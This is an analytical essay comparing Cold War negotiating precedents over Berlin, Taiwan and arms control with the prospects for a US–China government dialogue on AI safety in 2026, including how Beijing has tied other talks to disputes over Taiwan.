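West Germany did not sign the Quadripartite Agreement, but it could easily have wrecked it. The four powers had agreed that nothing would take effect until West and East German officials finished negotiating the detailed transit rules. West Germany's president, government and parliament also had to stop performing official acts in West Berlin that implied they governed there. West German electors had met in the city in March 1969 to choose a president, despite Soviet and East German protests, and they did not meet there again during the Cold War. West Germany also paid East Germany a yearly lump sum in place of tolls on the roads to West Berlin, which gave East Germany a financial reason to keep the roads open.

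Both blocs used linkage over Berlin. Bonn made clear that it would not ratify its 1970 treaty with Moscow without a satisfactory Berlin settlement. NATO governments also made a settlement a condition for the European security conference that Moscow wanted. After the ambassadors signed the Berlin agreement in September 1971, Moscow in turn refused to sign the final protocol, which would bring the agreement into force, until Bonn ratified the treaty. On 3 June 1972, after the West German parliament had approved the treaty, the four powers signed the protocol, and the Moscow treaty took effect the same day.

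Linkage worked here because each side could supply what the other asked for. Bonn sought open roads from Moscow in exchange for the parliamentary vote that Moscow wanted. The agreement's vague wording allowed them to make this exchange without either asking the other to abandon its legal view of Berlin.

Disputes continued after the agreement. When West Germany opened its Federal Environment Agency in West Berlin in 1974, the Soviet Union and East Germany protested that this went beyond maintaining ties, and East German guards obstructed the agency's staff on the transit roads. But the final protocol gave each of the four powers the right to call for consultations over any serious difficulty, and the wider arrangement held until German unification in 1990.

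### Fifteen years of talks in Geneva and Warsaw

The United States and China had no diplomatic relations when their ambassadors began meeting in Geneva on 1 August 1955. Beijing had been putting military pressure on small islands held by Taiwan's government, and that January Congress had authorised President Eisenhower to use force to protect Taiwan. The announced agenda was the return of civilians stranded in each other's countries, followed by "certain other practical matters". The ambassadors, U. Alexis Johnson and Wang Bingnan, reached an agreement on the civilians by 10 September. According to the Office of the Historian, it was the only formal agreement from the 136 meetings that they and their successors held, the last in February 1970.

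Johnson next proposed that both governments renounce force, including in the Taiwan area. Wang replied that how China recovered Taiwan was a matter of Chinese sovereignty and could not be a subject of the talks, according to the State Department's *Telegram 872 from Geneva*. He did want to discuss withdrawing American forces from the area. In *Telegram 1056 from Geneva*, Johnson reported telling Wang that "unclear or cloudy language", which might mean different things to each side, could not solve the problem. Sixteen years later, Kissinger spent several nights in Beijing looking for language that each side could interpret differently.

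Washington, like Beijing, refused to move on to other business. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' partisan account, *Sino-U.S. Ambassadorial Talks*, Washington insisted on a promise not to use force before it would discuss its trade embargo. By the same account, China proposed cultural contacts, visits by journalists and help with each other's court cases in 1956 and 1957, and the Americans rejected every proposal. American records confirm that the ambassadors discussed trade and journalists without result.

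The talks lapsed in December 1957 because Washington moved Johnson to another post and offered a lower-ranking replacement, whom Beijing would not accept. Washington named a new ambassador in July 1958, and the talks resumed in Warsaw that September, even though China had set off a military crisis over Taiwan three weeks earlier by shelling the offshore islands again.

By 1960 the two governments had reversed their positions on exchanging journalists. Washington proposed an exchange, and Wang responded with a draft that included the withdrawal of American forces from Taiwan. Beam (1960), the American ambassador, reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* that he rejected it on the spot. At the next meeting, in October, Wang repeated Beijing's recent statement that the two countries could not agree on minor matters until they had resolved the American "occupation"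 of Taiwan. Beam disagreed and asked about a Chinese proposal for a nuclear-free zone. Wang attacked American policy at the United Nations and postponed his answer until the next meeting.

Chinese diplomats still held this position in February 1970. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1970), Lei Yang, now China's representative, told the Americans that Taiwan "must be settled first" and called their other questions secondary. But he also offered to receive an American envoy in Beijing. A memorandum to Nixon, which Kissinger's deputy signed for him, recommended a positive reply. It conceded that Washington's refusal in 1955 to hold higher-level talks had helped make the ambassadors' meetings unproductive.

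Beijing's claim to Taiwan was the same as in 1955, but it now had a greater need for better relations with Washington. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and Chinese leaders feared a larger Soviet attack. The American ambassador in Warsaw thought an American envoy in Beijing would help them in their negotiations with Moscow. Concern about the Soviet Union gave both governments a reason to cooperate, and the careful wording of 1972 allowed them to do so.

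### The Shanghai Communiqué

Nixon visited China from 21 to 28 February 1972. In the closing communiqué, reprinted in the Wilson Center's *Joint Communique between the United States and China* (1972), the two governments stated their positions on Taiwan separately. Beijing called Taiwan a province of China and its "liberation" an internal affair, demanded the withdrawal of all American forces, and objected to any suggestion that the island's status remained undetermined.

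The American statement begins with an acknowledgment that "all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. Washington was noting that others held this view, without adopting it. The sentence fairly described the positions of the two governments, since Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taipei also claimed to rule all of China. It was much less fair to the people of Taiwan, who lived under martial law and had no vote on the matter.

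Washington then promised not to "challenge that position". The United States would break this promise by recognising Taiwan as an independent country, but not by declining to say who owns the island. A former American official wrote in a Stimson Center essay that it was easier to say what the policy is not, and he thought "no two Chinas" described it better than "one China".

The Americans also expressed an interest in a peaceful settlement "by the Chinese themselves". Washington could cite this statement to object to an invasion, while Beijing could cite it as an admission that outsiders should stay out. "With this prospect in mind", the United States affirmed the ultimate objective of withdrawing all its forces from Taiwan and promised to reduce them as tension in the area diminished. Many of those forces were supporting the war in Vietnam, so China had some reason to want that war to end.

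The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, Beijing, February 25, 1972* (1972) records how the negotiators arrived at these phrases. The Americans would not call Taiwan a "province". Qiao Guanhua, the vice foreign minister, proposed that the Chinese statement use "province" and the American one "part". He also asked Kissinger to drop a sentence about the "ultimate relationship" between Taiwan and the mainland, because it implied that the island might one day separate, and Kissinger did so at once. The withdrawal of troops was harder to settle. Kissinger understood that the Chinese did not want it to be conditional, but said that "we would like to imply to some extent that it is". The final wording let him imply a condition without stating one that Beijing would have had to accept.

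Nixon was less careful in private. *China/Taiwan* (Kan 2013) reports that he assured Zhou Enlai that "there is one China, and Taiwan is a part of China", and that American officials would stop calling Taiwan's status undetermined, "if I can control our bureaucracy". State Department officials had told Congress in 1969 and 1970 that the status was undetermined. Nixon's assurance did not bind Congress or later presidents, but it gave Chinese leaders reason to feel cheated when Americans retreated to the public wording. An ambiguous text carries the risk that a negotiator may get the other side to accept it by explaining privately what it means.

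Immediately after the passages on Taiwan, the two governments agreed to encourage contacts in science, technology, culture, sport and journalism, and to develop trade. Their ambassadors had failed to agree on several of these subjects for 15 years. A year later the two governments agreed to open liaison offices in each other's capitals, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (1973).

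### Normalization and the question of arms

In a communiqué issued on 15 December 1978, Washington recognised Beijing as the sole legal government of China from 1 January 1979. It also acknowledged "the Chinese position" that Taiwan is part of China, a view it had attributed in 1972 to Chinese people on both sides of the strait. In a 1982 statement that Kan quotes, Senator John Glenn complained that the change could make the United States look less like an observer of the dispute and more like a party that accepted Beijing's side.

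*The One-China Policy*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, reports that Beijing's negotiators insisted on translating "acknowledges" in the Chinese text as *chengren*, which is closer to "recognizes". Washington holds that only the English text expresses its position. As in Berlin, each government could show its own public the version it preferred.

The negotiators set aside American arms sales to Taiwan because they could not agree on them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) recounts. This let the two governments cooperate on other matters. Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on science and technology within weeks, and by the early 1980s Chinese technicians were helping the United States monitor Soviet missile tests from western China. But the arms sales continued under the Taiwan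 Relations Act.

### The 1982 communiqué and the Six Assurances

Beijing soon demanded that Washington end arms sales to Taiwan within a fixed period, and threatened to downgrade relations. Reagan refused to set a date. In the communiqué of 17 August 1982, he agreed that sales would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity, and said the United States intended to reduce them gradually, leading to an undefined "final resolution". Beijing described peaceful reunification as its "fundamental policy".

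Reagan regarded the reductions in arms sales to Taiwan as conditional on China's peaceful policy towards the island. In an internal memorandum quoted by Brookings, he called the "linkage" between the two a permanent imperative of American foreign policy. In a cable of 10 July 1982, published by the American Institute in Taiwan, Washington told Taiwan's president that a more hostile Chinese stance would invalidate any understanding on arms. Beijing considered its policy towards Taiwan an internal matter, so it had no reason to accept that Washington could judge it.

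The same cable contained what became known as the Six Assurances. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan’s Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) compares the cable's version with two from August and finds that they differ in how far they apply to the future.

| Subject | What Washington told Taiwan's president in July 1982 | Promise about the future? |
|---|---|---|
| A date for ending arms sales | It had not agreed to one | No |
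| Consulting Beijing before arms sales | It had not agreed to do so | No |
| Mediating between Taipei and Beijing | It had not agreed to a role | Only in the August versions |
| The Taiwan Relations Act | It had not agreed to revise it | No, though an official told the Senate there were no plans to |
| Sovereignty over Taiwan | It had not agreed to take a position | No |
| Pressing Taiwan to negotiate | It would never do so | Yes |

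Read literally, the assurance about consultation only records what Washington had refused to do in 1982, so a president could discuss sales with Beijing without contradicting it, although Taiwan's government would feel betrayed. The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* says that Trump's discussion with Xi of a delayed arms package goes against the spirit of the assurances. Bills before Congress would let lawmakers review any move to pause sales or negotiate with Beijing about them.

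US recognition of Beijing, the end of the defence treaty with Taipei and the withdrawal of US troops from Taiwan were one-time steps, so Washington and Beijing could stop arguing about them once they were done. Arms sales to Taiwan recur, and each large one requires a public notice to Congress. The 1982 communiqué contains no figures, no timetable and no way to compare an old aircraft with a new one, so every sale reopens the question of what Washington promised. The Berlin negotiators left the city's status vague but set exact rules for lorries, tolls and passports, and they provided for consultations when something went wrong. Washington and Beijing set no such rules for arms sales, and Washington told Taipei that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about them.

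### How far Taiwan resembles Berlin

The four powers disagreed about the extent of their rights in Berlin, but each accepted that the others had some, dating from Germany's defeat. Beijing does not accept that Washington has any rights in Taiwan, so it would have to concede its main point to sign a clause like the four powers' promise to respect one another's rights.

In the 1971 Berlin agreement, the four powers promised not to use force over the city. Moscow gave up little by agreeing, because about 12,000 American, British and French soldiers were stationed in West Berlin and an attack would have meant war with three nuclear powers. The American negotiator U. Alexis Johnson had asked China for much the same promise about Taiwan in 1955, but Wang Bingnan refused because it would have treated Taiwan as an international question. The United States withdrew its last troops from Taiwan in 1979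 as one of the conditions for normalizing relations with Beijing, and it is uncertain whether it would fight for the island. Beijing would therefore give up more than Moscow did by renouncing force.

By 1971 Moscow mainly wanted the West to accept the division of Europe, and it had never claimed West Berlin as Soviet territory. East Germany had stronger ambitions there, but Moscow could overrule it. Beijing claims all of Taiwan and sees the island's separation as a wrong to be put right. It can tolerate the present situation only while it believes unification remains possible.

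Taiwan's government, unlike West Germany's, consented to none of these arrangements. Bonn's consent allowed the Western powers to offer Moscow West German restraint. Washington cannot promise Beijing the same of Taiwan, especially after pledging never to press Taipei into negotiations. Taiwan's voters, who had no say in 1972, can also now reject the view that the communiqué attributed to all Chinese. When President Lee Teng-hui described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state ties" in 1999, Beijing renewed its threats of force, as Kan recounts, although Washington had not changed its policy.

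Berlin looked just as intractable in 1961, so Beijing's attitude may change as Moscow's did. For now, though, the Shanghai Communiqué is the closer precedent for AI talks. Chinese leaders agreed to cooperate without settling Taiwan because they had an urgent reason to, and because nothing in the text contradicted their claim. An AI agreement need not regulate anything in Taiwan, so it could avoid contradicting that claim more easily than a treaty about roads into Berlin could avoid the question of the city's status. Negotiators would face the difficulty again if they had to define where the agreement applied, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. They could then leave the area unnamed, as the ambassadors did in 1971.

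## How Beijing makes other talks depend on Taiwan

Careful wording helped Washington and Beijing reach agreements, but it could not stop either government from walking out of talks later. Beijing has broken off or postponed talks with Washington over Taiwan at least five times since 1992. It has mostly done this to talks about weapons or between the two armed forces, and has generally left trade talks alone. The AI dialogue agreed in 2026 does not clearly belong to either group, because it deals with a security risk but began inside the trade talks.

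### Five suspensions, 1992–2024

On 2 September 1992, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Texas factory that built F-16 fighters he would sell Taiwan up to 150 of them. He was behind in an election campaign, and Washington had refused to sell Taiwan such aircraft for a decade. Beijing considered the sale a breach of the 1982 communiqué. The next day, a Chinese vice foreign minister told the American ambassador that China would find it hard to stay in talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on restraining their arms sales to the Middle East. The talks had begun after the 1991 Gulf War. China stopped attending, and they never resumed.

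China had a reason to leave these talks in particular, since Washington was asking it to withhold missiles from the Middle East while selling fighters to Taiwan, which China claimed. But the five governments were already stuck on how to notify one another of arms sales, so China gave up little by leaving. It kept negotiating with Washington over trade, and on 10 October it signed an agreement to open its market to more American goods.

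Three years later, Congress pressed President Bill Clinton to let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, attend his reunion at Cornell University. The House voted for this 396 to 0 and the Senate 97 to 1. Secretary of State Warren Christopher had told China's foreign minister in April 1995 that a visit would be inconsistent with the United States' unofficial relations with Taiwan, but on 22 May the administration announced that Lee would get a visa. Beijing called off a visit by its defence minister, suspended expert talks on missile technology and nuclear energy, and recalled its ambassador. In July it began firing test missiles into the sea near Taiwan.

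The two foreign ministers still met on 1 August, and Clinton met President Jiang Zemin in New York on 24 October. Military relations took longer to recover, partly because China fired more missiles in March 1996 and Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The Chinese defence minister did not visit Washington until that December. China meanwhile stayed in the Geneva negotiations on a worldwide nuclear test ban and signed the treaty in September 1996. Leaving those talks would have hurt its standing with dozens of governments that had nothing to do with Lee's visa.

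On 29 January 2010 the Obama administration notified Congress of a $6.4 billion arms sale to Taiwan, including Patriot interceptors and Black Hawk helicopters. Beijing suspended military exchanges, postponed consultations on strategic security and arms control, and said it would impose sanctions on the companies involved, though there is little sign that it did. In April President Hu Jintao nevertheless went to Washington for Obama's nuclear security summit, and in May the two governments held their annual strategic and economic dialogue in Beijing. Senior military officials began meeting again in October. Defense Secretary Robert Gates visited Beijing in January 2011, about a week before Hu paid a state visit to Washington.

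China's broadest response followed a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House. She landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022, although President Joe Biden had said publicly that the military thought the trip was not a good idea. On 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China was cancelling talks between regional commanders, annual talks on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, illegal drugs and climate change.

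None of the eight measures touched trade or finance. Three weeks later, Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let American inspectors examine the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. Without it, those companies faced removal from American exchanges.

Climate talks resumed after 101 days, when Biden and Xi met in Bali. Military talks took much longer to resume, and Taiwan was only part of the reason. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken put off a trip to Beijing in protest. China also objected to American sanctions on its new defence minister. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts and cooperation against drugs when they met in California in November 2023, but the regional commanders did not speak until September 2024.

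By then Beijing had also stopped arms control talks. On 17 July 2024 foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was holding off on a new round because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. Officials had met only once, in November 2023, for the first such talks in about five years. Lin said China was willing to keep communicating if Washington respected its core interests, but did not say what that would require. Biden left office without a second round, and it is unclear whether the consultations have since resumed in that form. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three presidents reached an agreement on nuclear risks that November, but a statement by three leaders does not replace regular meetings between American and Chinese specialists.

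| Trigger | What Beijing cut | What it spared | Time to resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1992: sale of up to 150 F-16s | Five-power talks on arms sales to the Middle East | Trade talks | Never |
| May 1995: visa for Lee Teng-hui | Defence minister's visit; talks on missile technology and nuclear energy | Foreign ministers' meetings; test-ban negotiations | 5 months to a meeting of presidents; about 18 months to the defence minister's visit |
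| January 2010: $6.4 billion arms sale | Military exchanges; arms control consultations | Hu's April visit; strategic and economic dialogue | About 8 months to senior military talks |
| August 2022: Pelosi's visit | Three military channels; five kinds of cooperation | Trade and financial contacts; leaders' meetings | 101 days for climate; 15 months to an agreement on drugs and military contacts; 25 months for regional commanders |
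| July 2024: continued arms sales | Arms control consultations | Military, economic and AI contacts | No second round by January 2025; unclear since |

### What the suspensions cost and what ended them

Washington did not cancel the sale or admit it was wrong in any of these cases. Beijing came closest to winning a concession in 1995, when Clinton's officials reportedly assured it that visits by Taiwan's leaders would be rare. More often, talks resumed because both presidents wanted a successful summit. Military contacts recovered before Hu's visit in 2011 and after the California meeting in 2023. The timing of the next summit therefore seems to predict how long a suspension lasts better than the seriousness of the offence does.

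Beijing also tended to cut talks that Washington wanted more than it did. American officials have long sought military safety channels and information about China's nuclear forces, while Chinese officials have been wary of both. Beijing lost little by stopping these talks, so it could easily carry out the punishment. Washington also cared far more about arming Taiwan than about keeping the talks.

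Even a very large arms sale to Taiwan does not automatically lead Beijing to stop other talks. In August 2019 the first Trump administration approved the sale of 66 new F-16s for about $8 billion, more than the whole 2010 package. Beijing threatened sanctions on the companies involved but kept negotiating on trade, and the two governments signed a trade agreement five months later. In December 2025 the second Trump administration announced arms sales of $11 billion, the largest package ever. Beijing imposed sanctions on American arms companies, but the trade truce that the two governments had reached that autumn survived.

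### Beijing's reasons for linkage

Chinese officials see Taiwan as relevant to all talks with the United States because, in their view, the communiqués of 1972, 1978 and 1982 set the terms for the whole relationship. An American breach of those terms, they believe, damages everything built on them. In 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that cooperation on one subject could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert. Nixon made much the same argument for linkage in 1969.

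Chinese officials also have a more specific argument about arms control. Beijing regards the division from Taiwan as the result of an unfinished civil war, and Washington supplies weapons to the other side. Chinese officials can reasonably ask why they should discuss restraint in their own forces with a government that is strengthening an opponent on what they consider Chinese soil. The argument isn't merely a pretext, though it is weaker if one thinks the people of Taiwan are entitled to defend themselves.

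There is still some reason to suspect that the arms sales were a pretext in 2024. China had about 500 nuclear warheads that year, by common estimates, against roughly 3,700 in the American military stockpile. It was building more and had responded coolly to American proposals such as advance notice of missile launches. Like Khrushchev in the test-ban talks, Chinese leaders may have feared that openness would expose their weakness. They might have let the consultations lapse even without the arms sales, which gave them a way to blame Washington.

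The two governments also disagree about what military contacts are for. American officers generally think these contacts matter most when trust is lowest. Chinese officials have often treated trust as a precondition for them, and some Chinese analysts argue that good safety arrangements encourage the United States to send more ships and aircraft close to China. On that view, cancelling a meeting on safety at sea might discourage American patrols by making them riskier for Washington. This reasoning applies less well to AI accidents, which China has no obvious interest in making more dangerous.

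Finally, Beijing has few other ways to respond. Broad trade penalties would hurt Chinese exporters, and military action could start a war. Suspending a meeting is public, does little damage and is easy to reverse. American presidents have called off meetings for the same reasons, as Johnson did after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and Biden's administration did over the Chinese balloon.

None of Beijing's suspensions of talks stopped Washington from arming Taiwan. But Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk of the German Marshall Fund count three earlier pauses in arms sales (2005–06, 2007–08 and 2011–15) and write that they often happened because Washington worried about losing Chinese cooperation. If they are right, Beijing has gained more from Washington's fear that it would suspend talks than from suspending them.

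### AI talks in 2024

Beijing went ahead with the first US–China government talks on AI when it could have cited Taiwan as a reason to cancel them. Fudan University traces the talks to the Biden–Xi meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, where the two presidents agreed to hold them. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six days before Taiwan inaugurated a new president, Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a separatist. The Chinese armed forces held large exercises around the island three days after the inauguration.

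The Carnegie Endowment, which supported new talks in 2026, acknowledged that the Geneva meeting made no meaningful progress. American officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their country's AI industry. Beijing therefore had little to lose by attending, and its absence would not have mattered much to Washington.

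Beijing did not extend its July suspension of arms control consultations to AI. When Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in late August, Chinese officials still spoke of holding a second round of AI talks at an appropriate time. No second round took place before Biden left office. Beijing never gave Taiwan as the reason. An American election was approaching, and elections had delayed arms talks more than once during the Cold War.

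On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing agreed to this even though it had stopped its arms control consultations with Washington 122 days earlier and still would not hold regular talks about nuclear weapons. At the same meeting, Xi listed Taiwan among four red lines that the United States must not cross.

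The Lima statement was much easier for Beijing to accept than the consultations because it required no inspection, revealed nothing about China's forces and restricted no weapon that Beijing was known to want. In the consultations, American officials would have asked why China was building so many missiles. The statement is good evidence that Beijing will take a useful step on AI during a quarrel over Taiwan if the step requires few concessions and the two presidents can announce it themselves. It is much weaker evidence of whether Beijing would let technical specialists keep meeting, which the AI dialogue requires.

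### The summits of 2026 and the arms package

When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, Xi told him that Taiwan was the "most important issue" between their countries and warned of conflict if Washington mishandled it, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) says Beijing hoped to fend off new tariffs and export controls and to encourage Washington to "manage" Taiwan's behaviour. The White House's list of outcomes did not mention Taiwan, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*. But Trump told a television interviewer that arms sales to Taiwan could be "a very good negotiating chip".

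The bargaining chip was an arms package worth roughly $14 billion. Glaser and Munk report that Congress informally cleared it in January, but the White House had still not sent the formal notification required before a sale. Wu (2026), in *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled*, dates the pause to the period after the May summit. The administration says it needs munitions for the war with Iran. That may well be part of the explanation, but the war began only in late February, and Trump has said he discussed the sales with Xi "in great detail" and was holding the package "in abeyance". According to Glaser and Munk, many observers think he wants either to accommodate Xi or to use the sales as leverage.

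Taiwan's government has tried to sound calm. Its defence minister, Wellington Koo, said in September that Washington had assured him its policy was unchanged and had given no notice of changes to existing sales. He added that the 66 F-16s approved in 2019 were ready for delivery, about two years late. Production problems and the pandemic caused that delay, so a late delivery is not always a concession to Beijing.

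Beijing reportedly made its demand explicit that month. On 12 September, several unnamed people familiar with the relationship told the Japanese news agency Kyodo that China intended to cancel Xi's visit to Washington if the United States approved new arms sales beforehand. One of them also said China was being cooperative and not hindering dialogue. Washington approved no new package, and Xi arrived on 23 September.

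This looks like a successful threat, but the evidence is thin. Kyodo's sources were anonymous, and Washington had already been holding the package for months, so it might have kept holding it without the threat. Conditions did favour Beijing. Kyodo reported that Trump badly wanted a diplomatic success before November's congressional elections, which made the visit valuable to him. Beijing was asking only for a short delay, which he could grant by doing nothing.

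At the White House, Xi urged Trump to "maintain the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence", according to Glaser and Munk. American presidents have said only that they do not *support* independence, which leaves the matter to others. Trump had come close to Xi's wording in May, when he said he was not looking to have somebody go independent, but he did not adopt it in September and returned to the usual wording in Shenzhen.

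Glaser and Munk argue that Beijing sees the hold on the package as proof that it has a say in the timing of arms sales, if not a veto. They also warn that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when Washington lifts it. They want the administration to notify Congress of a small part of the package soon, and the rest later. This seems sensible, because a small sale would test Beijing's reaction with less risk. But no date is convenient. Wu quotes a Taiwanese professor, Ma Chun-wei, who said in September that two more summits that year gave both sides reason to put Taiwan aside for a time. The second summit is the Group of 20 meeting in Miami in December, and the trade truce ends soon after, on 10 January 2027.

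Each postponement also gives Beijing more to suspend. When Congress cleared the package in January, the two governments had no AI dialogue. If Trump releases it in 2027, they may have a working dialogue and an incident channel, and Beijing could suspend both in a new round of countermeasures.

### How the AI dialogue began

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the US side and that Beijing was still deciding which ministries to send. Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line. He hoped the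 two sides would then reach a common understanding of the main dangers, including AI agents escaping control and non-state groups misusing AI.

The two presidents endorsed this a few days later. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh of eight outcomes. It reports that the next exchange would take place in November and that the governments would set up a channel for AI incidents. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

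The incident channel was still mostly a plan in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff it, what kind of incident would call for a message, or what the recipient should do next. It cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack. That mistake would be especially likely during a confrontation over Taiwan, when both militaries would already be watching for cyberattacks.

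Beijing has been careful to present the AI dialogue as part of its wider relationship with Washington. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called exchanges on AI "integral to the vision of a constructive China-U.S. relationship", which both presidents had endorsed, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This could help the talks, because Xi has put his own prestige behind that relationship, but it also makes them harder to insulate from disputes over Taiwan. The full phrase includes "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and in Chinese diplomacy respect normally includes respect for China's core interests. If Beijing decided that an arms sale to Taiwan had destroyed the wider relationship, it could say that the AI dialogue had lost its basis.

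### Did the November exchange take place?

It is not clear that it did. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. On 10 November he said the presidents' meeting there would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. But a week later, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen, the governments had still not announced a date for a separate AI meeting.

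Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account does not mention a round of the dialogue, progress on the incident channel or a date for the next session. Bessent was in Shenzhen and talked to reporters about AI in military decisions, so he may have met Chinese officials on the subject without announcing it. The two governments may also count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Either would be much less than the working session Bessent had described nine days earlier.

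If officials missed the November date, nothing suggests that Taiwan was the cause. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting of about an hour, overshadowed by new American limits on AI chips and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Trump has also resisted strong rules on AI. Officials might have had too little ready to discuss.

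When Xi warned about Taiwan, according to the Chinese account published by Xinhua, he spoke of disruption to US–China relations as a whole. He exempted nothing, and Chinese officials have just described the AI dialogue as an integral part of those relations. Xi did not say that AI cooperation depended on Taiwan. His request that the two countries keep AI under human control comes immediately before the warning in the account, but the order is weak evidence of a link because such accounts run through a list of subjects.

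### A place in the trade talks

China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that He Lifeng and Bessent held it as the leaders of those consultations. However, the list of September outcomes puts the AI dialogue and the trade consultations under separate headings, and both China's foreign ministry and its commerce ministry speak about AI. The dialogue may therefore get its own staff and schedule, but for now it seems to rely on the trade negotiators.

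Economic talks are a promising place to discuss AI, since Beijing left trade talks alone when it suspended other talks over Taiwan in 1992, 2010 and 2022. In August 2024, a month after Beijing stopped the arms control consultations, Chinese and American financial officials met in Shanghai. Beijing has kept such talks going because it needs the American market and because uncertainty frightens investors.

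But the present channel dates only from 2025, when He Lifeng and Bessent began their consultations, and the New York round was the eighth. The talks have continued through one very large arms sale, but they have not faced anything like the missile tests of 1996 or the exercises that followed Pelosi's visit. It is encouraging that earlier trade talks survived those crises, though no one could rely on Beijing to put trade ahead of Taiwan if war seemed close.

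The trade talks also have their own disputes. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and questioned whether to meet Xi. The two presidents agreed to a truce at the end of that month. In a video call on 6 November 2026 with Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, He Lifeng expressed serious concern about new American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026). Ten days later Washington tightened its controls on AI chips again. An AI dialogue run by the foreign ministry and the State Department might have avoided these disputes, but one run by He and Bessent will put AI on the agenda of the same people who are fighting over tariffs and chips.

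Those negotiators may also be tempted to trade one for the other. Beijing could offer more cooperation on AI safety in return for looser chip controls, or Washington could offer chips as a reward. Such a package might give both governments a stronger reason to keep talking. It might equally stop them from agreeing on something simple, such as when to send an incident warning, until they had settled a much harder dispute over chips. Gorbachev's insistence on a single package at Reykjavik delayed the INF treaty in this way.

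He Lifeng and Bessent are economic officials, so they will need specialists who understand how laboratories test models and officers who can discuss military uses. Including these experts will make the meetings more useful, but also more like the security talks that Beijing has suspended before. Without them, the dialogue may be safe from suspension because it covers little of substance.

The AI dialogue could also stop while the trade talks continued. In 2022 Beijing chose which exchanges to suspend, cancelling a meeting on safety at sea but allowing an agreement on audits that its companies needed. In another dispute over Taiwan, He Lifeng could keep discussing tariffs with Bessent and decline to discuss AI.

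## Which Cold War lessons carry over to AI and Taiwan

Kissinger tried hard in 1969 to make arms talks depend on Vietnam, but he spent some of his last months arguing for AI talks with Beijing. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), he and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI privately when they met near San Francisco that November. They attached no conditions to the talks and did not mention Taiwan.

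Kissinger and Allison argued that Washington and Moscow had found "islands of shared interests" even while racing to build nuclear weapons. Neither wanted other states to get the bomb. Each feared that terrorists or rogue officers in the other country might seize one, so the two governments told each other how they guarded their weapons. Kissinger and Allison thought AI offered similar common ground, but they noted that, unlike nuclear weapons, AI was being developed by private companies, was hard to observe and count, and was moving too fast for long negotiations. They also dismissed proposals for a pause or a world authority, because no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival.

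Biden and Xi agreed at that meeting to hold AI talks. The same week, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* pointed to two complications: American controls on chip exports were a form of containment in the original Cold War sense, and Taiwan was about to hold an election. Washington was asking China to discuss the dangers of AI while denying it the chips needed to build AI, and most of those chips came from Taiwan.

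### How AI differs from the missiles of SALT

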